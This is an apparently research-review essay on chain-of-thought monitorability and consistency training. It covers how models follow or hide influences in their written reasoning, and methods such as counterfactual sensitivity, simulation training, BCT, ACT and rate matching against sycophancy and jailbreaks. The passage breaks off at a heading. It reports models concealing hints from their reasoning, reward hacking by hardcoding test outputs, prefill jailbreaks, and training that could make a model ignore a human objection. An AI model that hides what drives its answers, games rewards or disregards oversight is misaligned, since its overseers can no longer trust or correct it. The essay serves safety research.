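A reasoning model writes part of its own context. It works through a problem in text, then continues from that text to an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this written reasoning, or chain of thought, as a unique opportunity for AI safety, because people can monitor it for signs that a model intends to misbehave.

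For that to work, the answer has to come from the reasoning, and the reasoning has to mention whatever led to the answer. A model may settle on an answer and write a plausible justification that has no effect on it. It may also follow its reasoning exactly but leave out what led it to reason that way. Editing the reasoning can expose a justification that has no effect, but not an omitted cause.

### Corrupting one step

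Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether written steps constrain the answer in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their test is cleaner than asking a model to skip its reasoning, a request that models often don't obey:

1. Take a question that the model answered correctly in several steps.
2. Corrupt one step, for example by changing a number or asserting a wrong option.
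3. Delete everything after that step, so that no later text contains the right answer.
4. Have the model continue, and check whether it recovers or follows the error.

These are the percentages of cases in which each model ended with a wrong answer. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains a mix of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Test | Gemma-2-9B's ordinary accuracy | Wrong after edit, Gemma-2-9B | Wrong after edit, Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong after edit, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
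|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 3.9 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 22.3 | 62.8 | 2.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 40.9 | 65.5 | 16.8 |

Gemma nearly always recovered on easy problems, where it could rederive the answer from the question. On harder ones, it relied more on the existing text. The pattern also appears within MMLU, where every question has four options. The rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

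How often a model follows errors in the written reasoning depends on how hard the task is for that model. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three tests and followed more of the errors. The DeepSeek model, which had special training in reasoning, fits the pattern less well. It followed few errors even on tasks where it often failed, probably because it had learned to check its work.

The rate for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. In a random sample that two people labeled by hand, Gemma followed the error in 24% of those cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. That was still higher than the rates on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%). The type of edit can also matter. On multistep arithmetic, changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for misleading text.

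Even good reasoning contains steps the answer doesn't need. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's necessity as the probability that a correct answer becomes wrong when the step is replaced and a model rewrites the rest. In one version, removing steps with low necessity shortened the reasoning on GSM8K from about 114 words to 27, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The accuracy gain means little because the procedure had access to the correct answers, but the cut shows that most of the text was unnecessary.

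Written reasoning is therefore most informative on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and that limit is rising. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Penalizing an answer that survives a broken step

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, turned the editing test into a sensitivity constraint, which they call counterfactual sensitivity regularization (CSR). With $c$ for the model's reasoning, $c'$ for an edited copy and $y^*$ for the correct answer, training minimizes

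$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x, c) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c')\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. A small editor network makes one to three changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.
3. A checker confirms that the original reasoning was valid and that the edited version isn't. If either condition fails, the software skips the KL term.
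4. The model produces an answer distribution from each version of the reasoning.
5. The update favors the correct answer and pushes the two distributions apart.

The main experiments used Llama-2-13B. Sensitivity is the percentage of correctly answered questions for which a logical edit changed the answer. One baseline, a process reward model, scores each reasoning step:

| Test | Sensitivity, ordinary fine-tuning | Sensitivity, process reward model | Sensitivity, CSR | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CSR |
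|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.4 | 52.3 | 85.1 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 25.1 | 49.8 | 84.6 | 78.1 | 77.2 |
| ProofWriter (logical deduction) | 19.8 | 47.9 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 76.1 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | 28.7 | 41.4 | 67.3 | 70.8 | 70.1 |

CSR greatly increased sensitivity and lowered accuracy by about one point, and an efficient version added only 8.7% to the training computation. On PubMedQA, answers stayed the same after a harmless rewording 86.2% of the time with CSR, compared with 65.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, so the models had not simply become erratic.

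The comparison still favors CSR, because CSR trains directly on what the test measures and the baselines don't. Sensitivity was between 64% and 76% on types of edit not used in training. The editor also makes the task easier than it could be, because it is rewarded for edits that change the answer distribution and so targets steps that already affect the model's answer. An editor that targeted steps with no effect on the answer would be a harder test.

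Low sensitivity doesn't prove that a model ignored its reasoning, either. In one example, the edited reasoning contains "20+8=12". An ordinary model still answers 12, and the CSR model answers 28. Akter and colleagues treat the 28 as proof that the CSR model depends on its reasoning, but a model would also answer 12 if it copied the result from the edited text. Jia and Mu avoid this ambiguity by deleting everything after the corrupted step.

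CSR also discourages useful error correction. If a model notices the wrong sign and still gives the right answer, the KL divergence is low, so the loss penalizes the correction. As with masked images, a model could also inflate the divergence without reasoning any better. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) describes a related loss for small video-language models, which penalizes a correct answer after a corrupted chain of reasoning. The model still has the video, so the loss can penalize it for trusting the video over a false statement in the reasoning.

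### An answer can follow the reasoning and still have a hidden cause

Suppose a prompt says that a shop has 20 chairs, sells 8 in the morning and sells half in the afternoon, and asks how many are left. "Half" could mean half of the original 20 or half of the remaining 12. The user adds, "I think the answer is 2." A model might behave like this:

| Condition | Written reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
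| With the user's suggestion | 20 − 8 = 12. Half of 20 is 10. 12 − 10 = 2 | 2 |
| Same prompt, last minus sign changed to plus | 20 − 8 = 12. Half of 20 is 10. 12 + 10 | 22 |
| Without the suggestion | 20 − 8 = 12. Half of 12 is 6. 12 − 6 = 6 | 6 |

The answer follows the edited step exactly. If the probability of answering 2 falls from 95% to 1% after the edit, the divergence is about 4.2 nats, and CSR rewards the model for it. Every calculation in the original reasoning is also correct, so the checker does not flag it. But the model chose its meaning of "half" because of the user's suggestion, which the reasoning never mentions. Only removing the suggestion from the prompt reveals its effect.

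So "the answer changes when the reasoning is edited" doesn't imply "the reasoning is faithful". Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, provide direct evidence. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle with GRPO and added various rewards for dependence on the reasoning. They then inserted hints into new problems and, when a hint changed the answer, checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it:

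| Training | Accuracy on new kinds of puzzle | Acknowledged the hint | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 20.2% | 0.106 |
| Reward for correctness only | 41.8% | 18.8% | 0.139 |
| Plus reward if cutting off the reasoning changes the answer | 34.2% | 4.8% | 0.154 |
| Plus reward if an inserted mistake changes the answer | 43.0% | 16.1% | 0.159 |
| Plus reward if scrambling the steps makes the answer less likely | 46.8% | 34.0% | 0.218 |

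Rewarding sensitivity to inserted mistakes, the method in the table most similar to CSR, left the model less open about hints than before training. In some answers, as in the chair example, the model wrote the correct expression but then gave it the false value from the hint without mentioning the hint. Self-correction, measured by words such as "wait", appeared in 12% of responses, compared with 18% when the model was rewarded only for correct answers.

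Rewarding sensitivity to truncation had a different side effect. The reasoning shrank to about 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the correctness reward, and often didn't derive the answer. If the reasoning contains little useful information, the answer is close to a guess, so truncating the reasoning can easily change it.

Scrambling reorders the steps without changing their content. It produced the highest accuracy and the most acknowledgment, but also the most sycophancy and fewer refusals of impossible questions. If the sycophancy score is the share of prompts on which a hint changed the answer, then the share on which a hint did so without being acknowledged would have risen from about 8% before training to 14% afterwards ($0.106 \times 0.798$ and $0.218 \times 0.66$), even though the model acknowledged a larger fraction of the hints it followed.

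### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the model's other answers

A more direct approach is to change the prompt, see what the model does, and train its reasoning to reveal that. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this in five steps:

1. Make pairs of questions. In one setting, the original includes a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the changed version leaves it out. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for instance by asking for the least instead of the most.
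2. Have the model reason about and answer both questions.
3. Show the original question, reasoning and answer to a second model, the simulator, and have it predict the answer to the changed question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. Have the first model rewrite unfaithful reasoning, with up to 10 attempts to make the simulator's prediction correct.
5. Train on the good and bad versions, then repeat for up to six rounds.

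For faithful reasoning and its answer $(c^+, y^+)$ and an unfaithful version $(c^-, y^-)$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -R \log p_\theta(c^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; 0.4\, R \log\big(1 - p_\theta(c^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

The weight $R$ depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents numerical errors. In the chair example, the simulator would read reasoning that doesn't mention the user and predict that the model answers 2 without the suggestion. The model actually answers 6 without it, so training would discourage that reasoning.

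This loss trains the model to disclose the professor's influence. It doesn't make the answer depend on the reasoning or discourage the model from following the professor. One test question was whether a woman was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the user suggested that she wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with the user. In its reasoning, it mentioned the user's opinion but didn't say that the opinion had affected the answer. After training, it argued that she was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and again answered that she wasn't.

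Hase and Potts add many prompts without the cue to the training data, along with the model's own answers, to keep its behavior on such prompts stable. This is the replay version of a context-ablated anchor. The answers come from the model as it is at the start of each round instead of from one frozen copy, so small changes could build up across rounds.

Hase and Potts measured the results on cues with the G-mean:

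$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

Recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies as uninfluenced. A simulator that never flags an answer as cue-influenced scores zero, even if cues rarely influence answers. The paper's headline gain of 35 points in monitor accuracy is on this measure. Across four datasets, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gained between 31 and 48 points. On one of them, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with a false alarm rate below 3%.

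The trained Qwen3-235B scored 25 points higher than the same model with the best prompt, and the trained gpt-oss-120b scored 35 points higher than its best result from changing the reasoning effort. Rewriting also beat pure reinforcement learning on cues that the model hadn't seen in training, with a G-mean of 81% compared with about 67%. Rewriting usually lowered accuracy on the questions themselves by one or two points.

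However, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points on general changes to the question. In two of the four datasets, a simulator that saw only the answer also improved, so the model's answers had become more predictable without the reasoning becoming more informative. There was no improvement on MMLU, and skill at one kind of change didn't transfer to the other.

The models seem to have learned to admit that a suggestion swayed them, a narrower skill than explaining their answers. The training carried over to new suggestions in favor of an answer, but hardly to cues against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favor and only from 53% to 57% on cues against. Developers therefore can't assume that a model trained to admit a few kinds of influence will admit others.

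### Reducing the direct path from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how reinforcement learning updates the model. They want information to travel from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, but the answer's tokens can also attend to the prompt directly. The model writes its responses and earns rewards as usual, and then the software makes one of four changes to the update:

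| Method | Change during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | Answer tokens can't attend to the prompt |
| Gradient mask | They can, but a stop-gradient prevents training from strengthening that connection |
| CoT gradient | Only computations at the reasoning tokens directly change the weights |
| FACT | A small, deliberately harmful disturbance makes the prompt's internal representation less reliable |

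All four leave the direct path open when the model is in use. They only make training less likely to exploit it.

In one experiment, Gemma3-1B solved arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary GRPO trained the model to follow the hint, usually without mentioning it. All four methods raised the mention rate, but a response counted as mentioning the hint if the hinted number appeared anywhere in its reasoning. The chair example would count as a mention because its reasoning ends in 2.

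A second experiment, on code repair, is more convincing. Gemma3-4B could earn full reward by writing a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. Under every method, it passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, its reasoning almost never showed the table. With the other three methods, the reasoning often showed it, most consistently with CoT gradient, so a person reading it could see how the model cheated. A 12-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

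The effect also extended to shortcuts absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. The model trained with CoT gradient followed them about as often as the ordinarily trained model, and the two had similar accuracy when there was no hint. The ordinarily trained model explicitly acknowledged the hints less often as training continued, while the rate held steady with CoT gradient. The two masks required too much computation to test on a model this size.

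### Whose reliance a metric measures

Jia and colleagues evaluate reasoning by three properties. It is sufficient if someone could infer the answer from it, complete if the prompt adds nothing further about the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. Two of their measures are KL divergences:

$$\text{Direct effect} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, c) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid c)\big), \qquad \text{Necessity} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, c) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

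The direct effect should be small and the necessity large. Necessity is the same divergence used earlier to measure dependence on a document, but with the written reasoning as the context instead of the document.

The chair example has all three properties. Its reasoning determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing once the reasoning is known, and editing the reasoning changes the answer. The suggestion influenced the answer entirely through the reasoning, but the reasoning never mentioned it. Because the three properties don't guarantee that a reader can see what influenced the answer, researchers need to test for disclosure separately.

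The necessity measure can also rank models in the wrong order. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3% of the time, but Qwen had the lower necessity score. This is possibly because a model can take a hinted answer straight from the prompt when its reasoning is removed, even if that reasoning had credited the hint. Jia and colleagues prefer a gradient-based measure, which compares how strongly small changes to the prompt and to the reasoning would affect the answer. It ranked the two models correctly, but a random measure would also rank two models correctly half the time.

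If researchers can't run the trained model on altered inputs and use a reference model instead, the score measures how much the reference model relies on the written reasoning, which may differ from how much the trained model does. Removing the reasoning makes little difference to a reference model that can solve the problem from the prompt alone, even if the trained model needed that reasoning. If the reference model can't solve the problem, it may rely heavily on a justification that the trained model wrote after settling on its answer.

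The same caution applies to the scrambling reward. Yu, Chen and colleagues calculate it with a frozen copy of the model from before training, so a high score means that the order of the steps affects that copy's answer. Their hint tests are better evidence because they ran those on the trained model. A developer who wants to know whether a model's reasoning is faithful also needs to test the trained model, both by editing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes and by removing suspected influences from the prompt to see whether the answer depended on something the reasoning left out.

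## Training a model to ignore an input

In the chair problem, the user's remark "I think the answer is 2" changed the model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Counterfactual simulation training would teach the model to report this influence, while an invariance constraint aims to remove it, so that the model gives the same answer with or without the remark. Developers use such constraints against sycophancy, the influence of irrelevant images, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model won't refuse it.

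### The model's own answer as the target

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't require anyone to write example answers:

1. Ask the model a clean question, such as "What is 2+2?", and save its answer, "4".
2. Add a cue to the question, such as "A math expert usually answers 5."
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved answer to the altered prompt.

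With $c$ for the added cue and $p_0$ for the model before training, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \log p_\theta(\tilde y_t \mid x, c, \tilde y_{<t})$$

Minimizing this loss on enough answers minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,c))$, by the same expansion that justified replay. BCT therefore trains the model to respond to a prompt with the context as if the context were missing. The context-ablated anchor has the same target, the frozen model's output without the context, but it trains the new model to match that target only when the context is absent. An anchored model can therefore still respond to the context in any way.

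A similar idea appeared the same year in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which proposed that models follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. Its "context ignorance" training taught the model to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting lower-ranked instruction. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), AI providers now train models to trust system and user instructions more than text returned by tools. An attacker who forges a higher-ranked label therefore gives the enclosed text more influence.

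### Training outputs or internal states

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that works inside the model. In this Google DeepMind study, activation consistency training (ACT) makes the model's internal activations on the altered prompt match those on the clean one:

$$L_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(x,c) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{0,t,l}(x)\big) \big\|^2$$

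Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, $h_0$ is the same activation before training, and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. The loss covers only the final tokens that both prompts share, because training became unstable when the loss covered every position.

An experiment without training suggested that this could work. When the researchers copied a small model's activations from the clean prompt into the altered one, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time instead of 49%.

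They then trained four open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, with separate runs for sycophancy and jailbreaks. They also tried fine-tuning on answers from older models, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which favors the clean answer over the model's current answer to the altered prompt. These are the percentages for Gemini:

| Training | Avoids sycophancy | MMLU accuracy | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
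|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| Older models' answers | 81.4 | 66.4 | 11.2 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 73.0 | 89.6 | 3.5 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 73.1 |

Gemini already resisted most sycophantic cues, so it had little to gain. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, improved from 67.8% to 80.1% with ACT and 79.5% with BCT. On jailbreaks, BCT was much more effective than ACT but also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. The test used 105 harmless requests chosen because they look harmful, so unnecessary refusals would be less common in ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would help, but they didn't test this.

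One reason to prefer output-level training is that some attacks leave no clean activations to match. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. All the prompt's tokens come before the attack, so their activations are the same with or without it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that BCT stopped these attacks completely, while two methods that matched internal states barely helped.

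Gautam and colleagues also used BCT to repair inoculation prompting, since a system prompt can bring back inoculated behaviors. They treated the inoculation prompt as the cue and the model's ordinary answers as the target, which reduced misalignment under the prompt to nearly zero in three models. But BCT can also affect behaviors it wasn't meant to change. When they used it to keep a model calm and engaged after repeated rejection, the model became worse at refusing jailbreaks.

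### How good the clean answer has to be

Consistency training teaches a model to copy whatever it does on clean prompts, so Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples where the model had refused the clean request. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the clean behavior is bad, using models they had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave. ACT raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0, though the BCT increase could be chance. Africa and Mani explain that the models' answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too.

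The same methods reduced reward hacking by 55.2 and 48.5 points. Africa and Mani suggest that hacking is a less stable habit than flattery, so it is less likely to persist through consistency training. In either case, a developer should test the clean answers before using them as targets.

How the model learns from the target also matters. BCT trains on answers saved in advance, which differ from what the model would write under pressure. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's own answers to the altered prompt. A frozen copy of the model, given only the clean prompt, scores each token of those answers, and training minimizes the reverse KL divergence between the model and the copy. Across three models, this reduced the sycophancy rate from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for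 BCT. It also largely avoided the capability losses caused by BCT, such as a 28-point drop on a mathematics test.

Irrelevant images are a simpler case because the clean answer is usually better. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, added up to five unrelated pictures to questions about one image and screened out any picture that could answer the question. Telling the models which image mattered recovered little of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a KL penalty toward its own single-image answer raised accuracy with five distractors by an average of 16 points, and performance on single images didn't suffer. (An answer counted as correct only if the model was right under every rotation of the options.)

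### Matching rates instead of whole answers

A clean answer never mentions the cue, so BCT trains the model not to mention it either. The model could learn to leave the cue out of its reasoning while still following it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) avoid this pressure in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* by constraining only how often a chosen behavior occurs.

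For each question, the model writes $N$ answers to the cued prompt and $N$ to the clean one. Let $T_i$ be 1 if cued answer $i$ picks the suggested option and 0 otherwise, $p_c$ the average of $T_i$, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate for the clean prompt. Each cued answer earns

$$r_i = -(p_c - p_{\text{ref}})(T_i - p_c)$$

If the model picks the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, an answer with that option gets a reward of −0.21 and any other answer gets +0.14. When the rates are equal, all rewards are zero. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the model can mention the cue without a direct penalty.

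Imran and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20b on prompts that included an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on that cue and five other kinds of cue. BCT reduced the influence of the trained cue more than rate matching did. On the other five, rate matching did as well as BCT for Llama and better for gpt-oss, where BCT had no significant average effect.

The larger difference was in disclosure. When a cue changed the answer, models trained with BCT mentioned the cue much less often than they did before training. Training on clean prompts alone didn't have this effect. Rate matching caused no significant drop in disclosure on any of the five new cues, but it did cause one on the trained cue for gpt-oss. The study compared a single answer with the cue to a single answer without it, and the questions were very hard, so some of the changes attributed to cues were probably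 due to chance.

Rate matching also doesn't require a clean prompt, because the target can be the average rate across several versions of a prompt. This would suit features that nobody can fully remove, such as signs that the model is being tested. However, all the reported experiments used a clean prompt as the reference. Without one, the rates could converge on a bad value, since the reward doesn't determine which rate is right. The paper also describes an optional reward that holds each reference rate at its value before training, much as a context-ablated anchor holds an output, but no experiment used it.

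The method needed only 64 questions, but it used 128 answers to each of the two versions of every question, or 16,384 answers in total. BCT used 2,048 cued examples and 2,048 general ones.

### When an absorbed instruction returns

On-policy distillation is one way to make a system prompt unnecessary. It trains a student model that doesn't see the prompt to match a teacher that does. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the student often did worse when given the prompt again, even on questions it could answer without it.

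The reason is that ordinary distillation constrains only the student's without-context output. Their method, no-context anchoring (NCA), adds a second term. With $f$ for the teacher,

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, f(\cdot \mid x,c)\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}[p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)] \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,c)\big)$$

The first term teaches the student to work without the prompt. The second makes its answers with the prompt match its answers without it. A training step works as follows:

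1. The student answers a request without the prompt.
2. The teacher, which sees the prompt, predicts each token of that answer. The first KL compares its predictions with the student's.
3. The student predicts the same tokens again, this time with the prompt. The second KL compares these predictions with its earlier ones, which the stop-gradient holds fixed.
4. The update reduces the sum, with $\beta$ usually at 0.5.

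Each step requires one extra forward pass. By Pinsker's inequality, a small second term also limits how much restoring the prompt can change the student's accuracy on average.

Wang and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and task, including medical questions, classification of harmful content, mathematics and two text games. They measured harm, the share of questions answered correctly without the prompt that the student got wrong with it. NCA reduced harm in 12 of the 14 and by an average of 7.2 percentage points. Three text-game settings accounted for about two-thirds of the total reduction. These examples show the range of results, with ordinary distillation before each arrow and NCA after it:

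| Student and task | Accuracy without prompt | Accuracy with prompt | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 74.8 → 74.7 | 65.3 → 75.3 | 15.7 → 1.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Sokoban | 51.0 → 52.6 | 32.8 → 53.6 | 35.7 → 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 63.8 → 69.5 | 52.6 → 65.4 | 41.2 → 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical questions | 58.9 → 62.5 | 63.8 → 61.8 | 11.8 → 7.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, FrozenLake | 73.4 → 74.5 | 86.5 → 70.1 | 5.6 → 13.3 |

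In the last two rows, the prompt was still useful after ordinary distillation, and NCA made the student use it less. Across the full results, NCA raised accuracy with the prompt in all nine settings where putting the prompt back had lowered accuracy, and reduced it in four of the five settings where the prompt still helped. NCA therefore works best when the student has already absorbed everything useful in the prompt.

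All the results come from single training runs. The games and mathematics tests also used randomly sampled answers, so part of the measured harm is due to chance. After NCA, Qwen3-1.7B scored 62.0% on mathematics both with and without the prompt, but its measured harm was 14.3%.

### Why matching both outputs to the teacher worked less well

If the student's outputs with and without the prompt both matched the teacher exactly, they would also match each other. Wang and colleagues trained each output toward the teacher separately, with no loss term comparing the two. On medical questions with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with the prompt fell to about 66% after 10 steps before slowly recovering, and accuracy without the prompt improved more slowly than under any other method.

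They suggest that the student's outputs with and without the prompt can approach the teacher's in different ways. Suppose the teacher chooses equally between two good answers, A and B. If the student picks A 80% of the time without the prompt and B 80% of the time with it, each output is 0.19 nats from the teacher's, but the two are 0.83 nats apart. NCA directly penalizes the distance between the student's two outputs.

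Other changes to the loss also made it less effective on this task. Without the stop-gradient, the student did little better than with ordinary distillation. Reversing the KL worked at first, but accuracy declined after about 30 steps and ended below ordinary distillation. A symmetric version, which pulled each output toward the other, was less stable and ended with lower accuracy than NCA.

### Which output the stop-gradient moves

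Suppose a model goes ahead with a risky plan 90% of the time on its own and 10% of the time after a person objects. The KL divergence between these outputs is 1.76 nats, whichever one the stop-gradient holds fixed. But its position determines what the model learns:

| Output held fixed | Output that training moves | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Without the objection | With the objection | To go ahead 90% of the time despite the objection |
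| With the objection | Without the objection | To go ahead only 10% of the time, even if nobody objects |
| Neither | Both | Some rate that both outputs share |

The first row, the NCA term, teaches the model to ignore the person. The second makes the objection part of the model's ordinary behavior. Han and colleagues use both arrangements, with a frozen copy of the model providing the fixed output. To reduce sycophancy, they give the copy the prompt without the user's opinion. To make the model more aware of hazards, they add a relevant safety fact to the copy's prompt, and the model learns to mention that fact even when its own prompt leaves it out.

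In all three rows, a perfectly trained model would no longer respond to the objection. A context-ablated anchor would keep the 90% rate when nobody objects but let the model stop when someone does.

### What happens to correct hints

None of these experiments trained a model to ignore a human correction or a safety instruction. But Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, showed a similar drawback with hints in multiple-choice questions. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, rate matching and a method that matches attention patterns, then tested both hints that named the right answer and hints that named a wrong one.

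Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint on more than half of the questions they would otherwise have answered wrongly. After training, they followed both far less often, and correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The drop for correct hints minus the drop for wrong hints ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points.

This follows from the loss, which is lowest when the model ignores the hint altogether. The training target, Gemma's clean answer, can also be wrong. The hint named the correct answer in 239 training examples, and in 144 of those the target disagreed with it, so BCT trained the model to reject a correct hint.

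The training didn't reliably remove the influence of wrong hints either. The training hints came before the question, and most methods worked much less well when the hint came after the answer options. ACT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints at the end of the prompt. Placing training hints in several positions made BCT work better on hints at the end, but on Llama it halved BCT's effect on hints at the start.

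Gupta and colleagues also traced the remaining errors to a few attention heads that carry hints to the answer. Resetting those heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads. The models had learned to give hints less weight but still had the mechanism for following them. The models were small and answered without written reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

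### Deciding which inputs to ignore

Before applying an invariance constraint, a developer can ask whether the input should ever change the right output. It should if it contains evidence about the answer, or if it comes from someone with the authority to direct the model. An input has no evidential value when

$$P(y^* \mid x, c) = P(y^* \mid x)$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer. Only inputs with neither evidence nor authority are safe to ignore completely. The question applies to the whole class of inputs. If every correction in the training data happens to be mistaken, the model may learn to ignore good corrections too.

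| Input | Evidence? | Authority? | What to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated picture | No | No | Ignore it |
| Command inside a retrieved web page | The page may contain some | No | Ignore the command but use the facts |
| User's opinion on a factual question | Sometimes | No | Weigh it |
| Human correction with reasons | Yes | Often | Heed it |
| Developer's safety instruction | Not required | Yes | Heed it |

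A system prompt that the model has already absorbed is harder to classify. Ignoring it does no harm while it stays the same, but a developer may later change it. Wang and colleagues mostly tested what happens when the same prompt returns, so it isn't clear whether a model trained with NCA would follow a revised one. Until someone tests this, using NCA on a prompt that people rely on for control would be risky.

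Jailbreaks have a similar problem because the framing they use can also be legitimate. A request for a scammer's dialogue in a screenplay may come from a screenwriter or from someone who wants a working scam. A model trained to ignore the fictional setting treats both requests alike, which may partly explain why BCT increased unnecessary refusals.

A user's stated belief can be both social pressure and evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model gives A a 60% chance. The user says B, and users are right about such questions 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds of A to B become $0.6 \times 0.2$ to $0.4 \times 0.8$, so B now has a 73% chance and the model should change its answer. If the model had started with 95% confidence in A, it should still answer A, with 83% confidence. If users were right only half the time, their opinion should have no effect.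 A consistency loss trains the model to ignore the user in all these cases.

Gupta and colleagues tried building this calculation into BCT by shifting the targets toward the hint, as if it were right 80% of the time. Another version used the answer key to keep correct targets and fix some wrong ones. Both versions mostly weakened the training, so the models followed more hints than after ordinary BCT, including wrong ones.

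This may reflect how models process other people's claims. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that sycophancy and useful updating rise and fall together across models and methods for reducing sycophancy, with a correlation of 0.90 for open models. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) finds that yielding to unsupported pressure and revising an answer after real evidence rely on overlapping neurons and attention heads. Reducing one often reduced the other, even when the researchers trained for both goals at once.

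The overlap varied between models and tasks, so better separation may be possible. Gupta and colleagues cite a study that trained models by reinforcement learning with hints that were right half the time, rewarding correct answers whether or not the hint was right. The models still performed well when the hint was right. But this approach requires an answer key, which consistency training was designed to do without.

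## Making a model depend on instructions and oversight signals

A model should heed signals such as a manager's approval, a user's correction or a written policy. To make a model depend on one of these signals, a developer could train it with the signal present and anchor its behavior when the signal is absent. No published experiment appears to do this. The closest evidence comes from work on agents, which are models that act through software tools.

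### The nearest experiments

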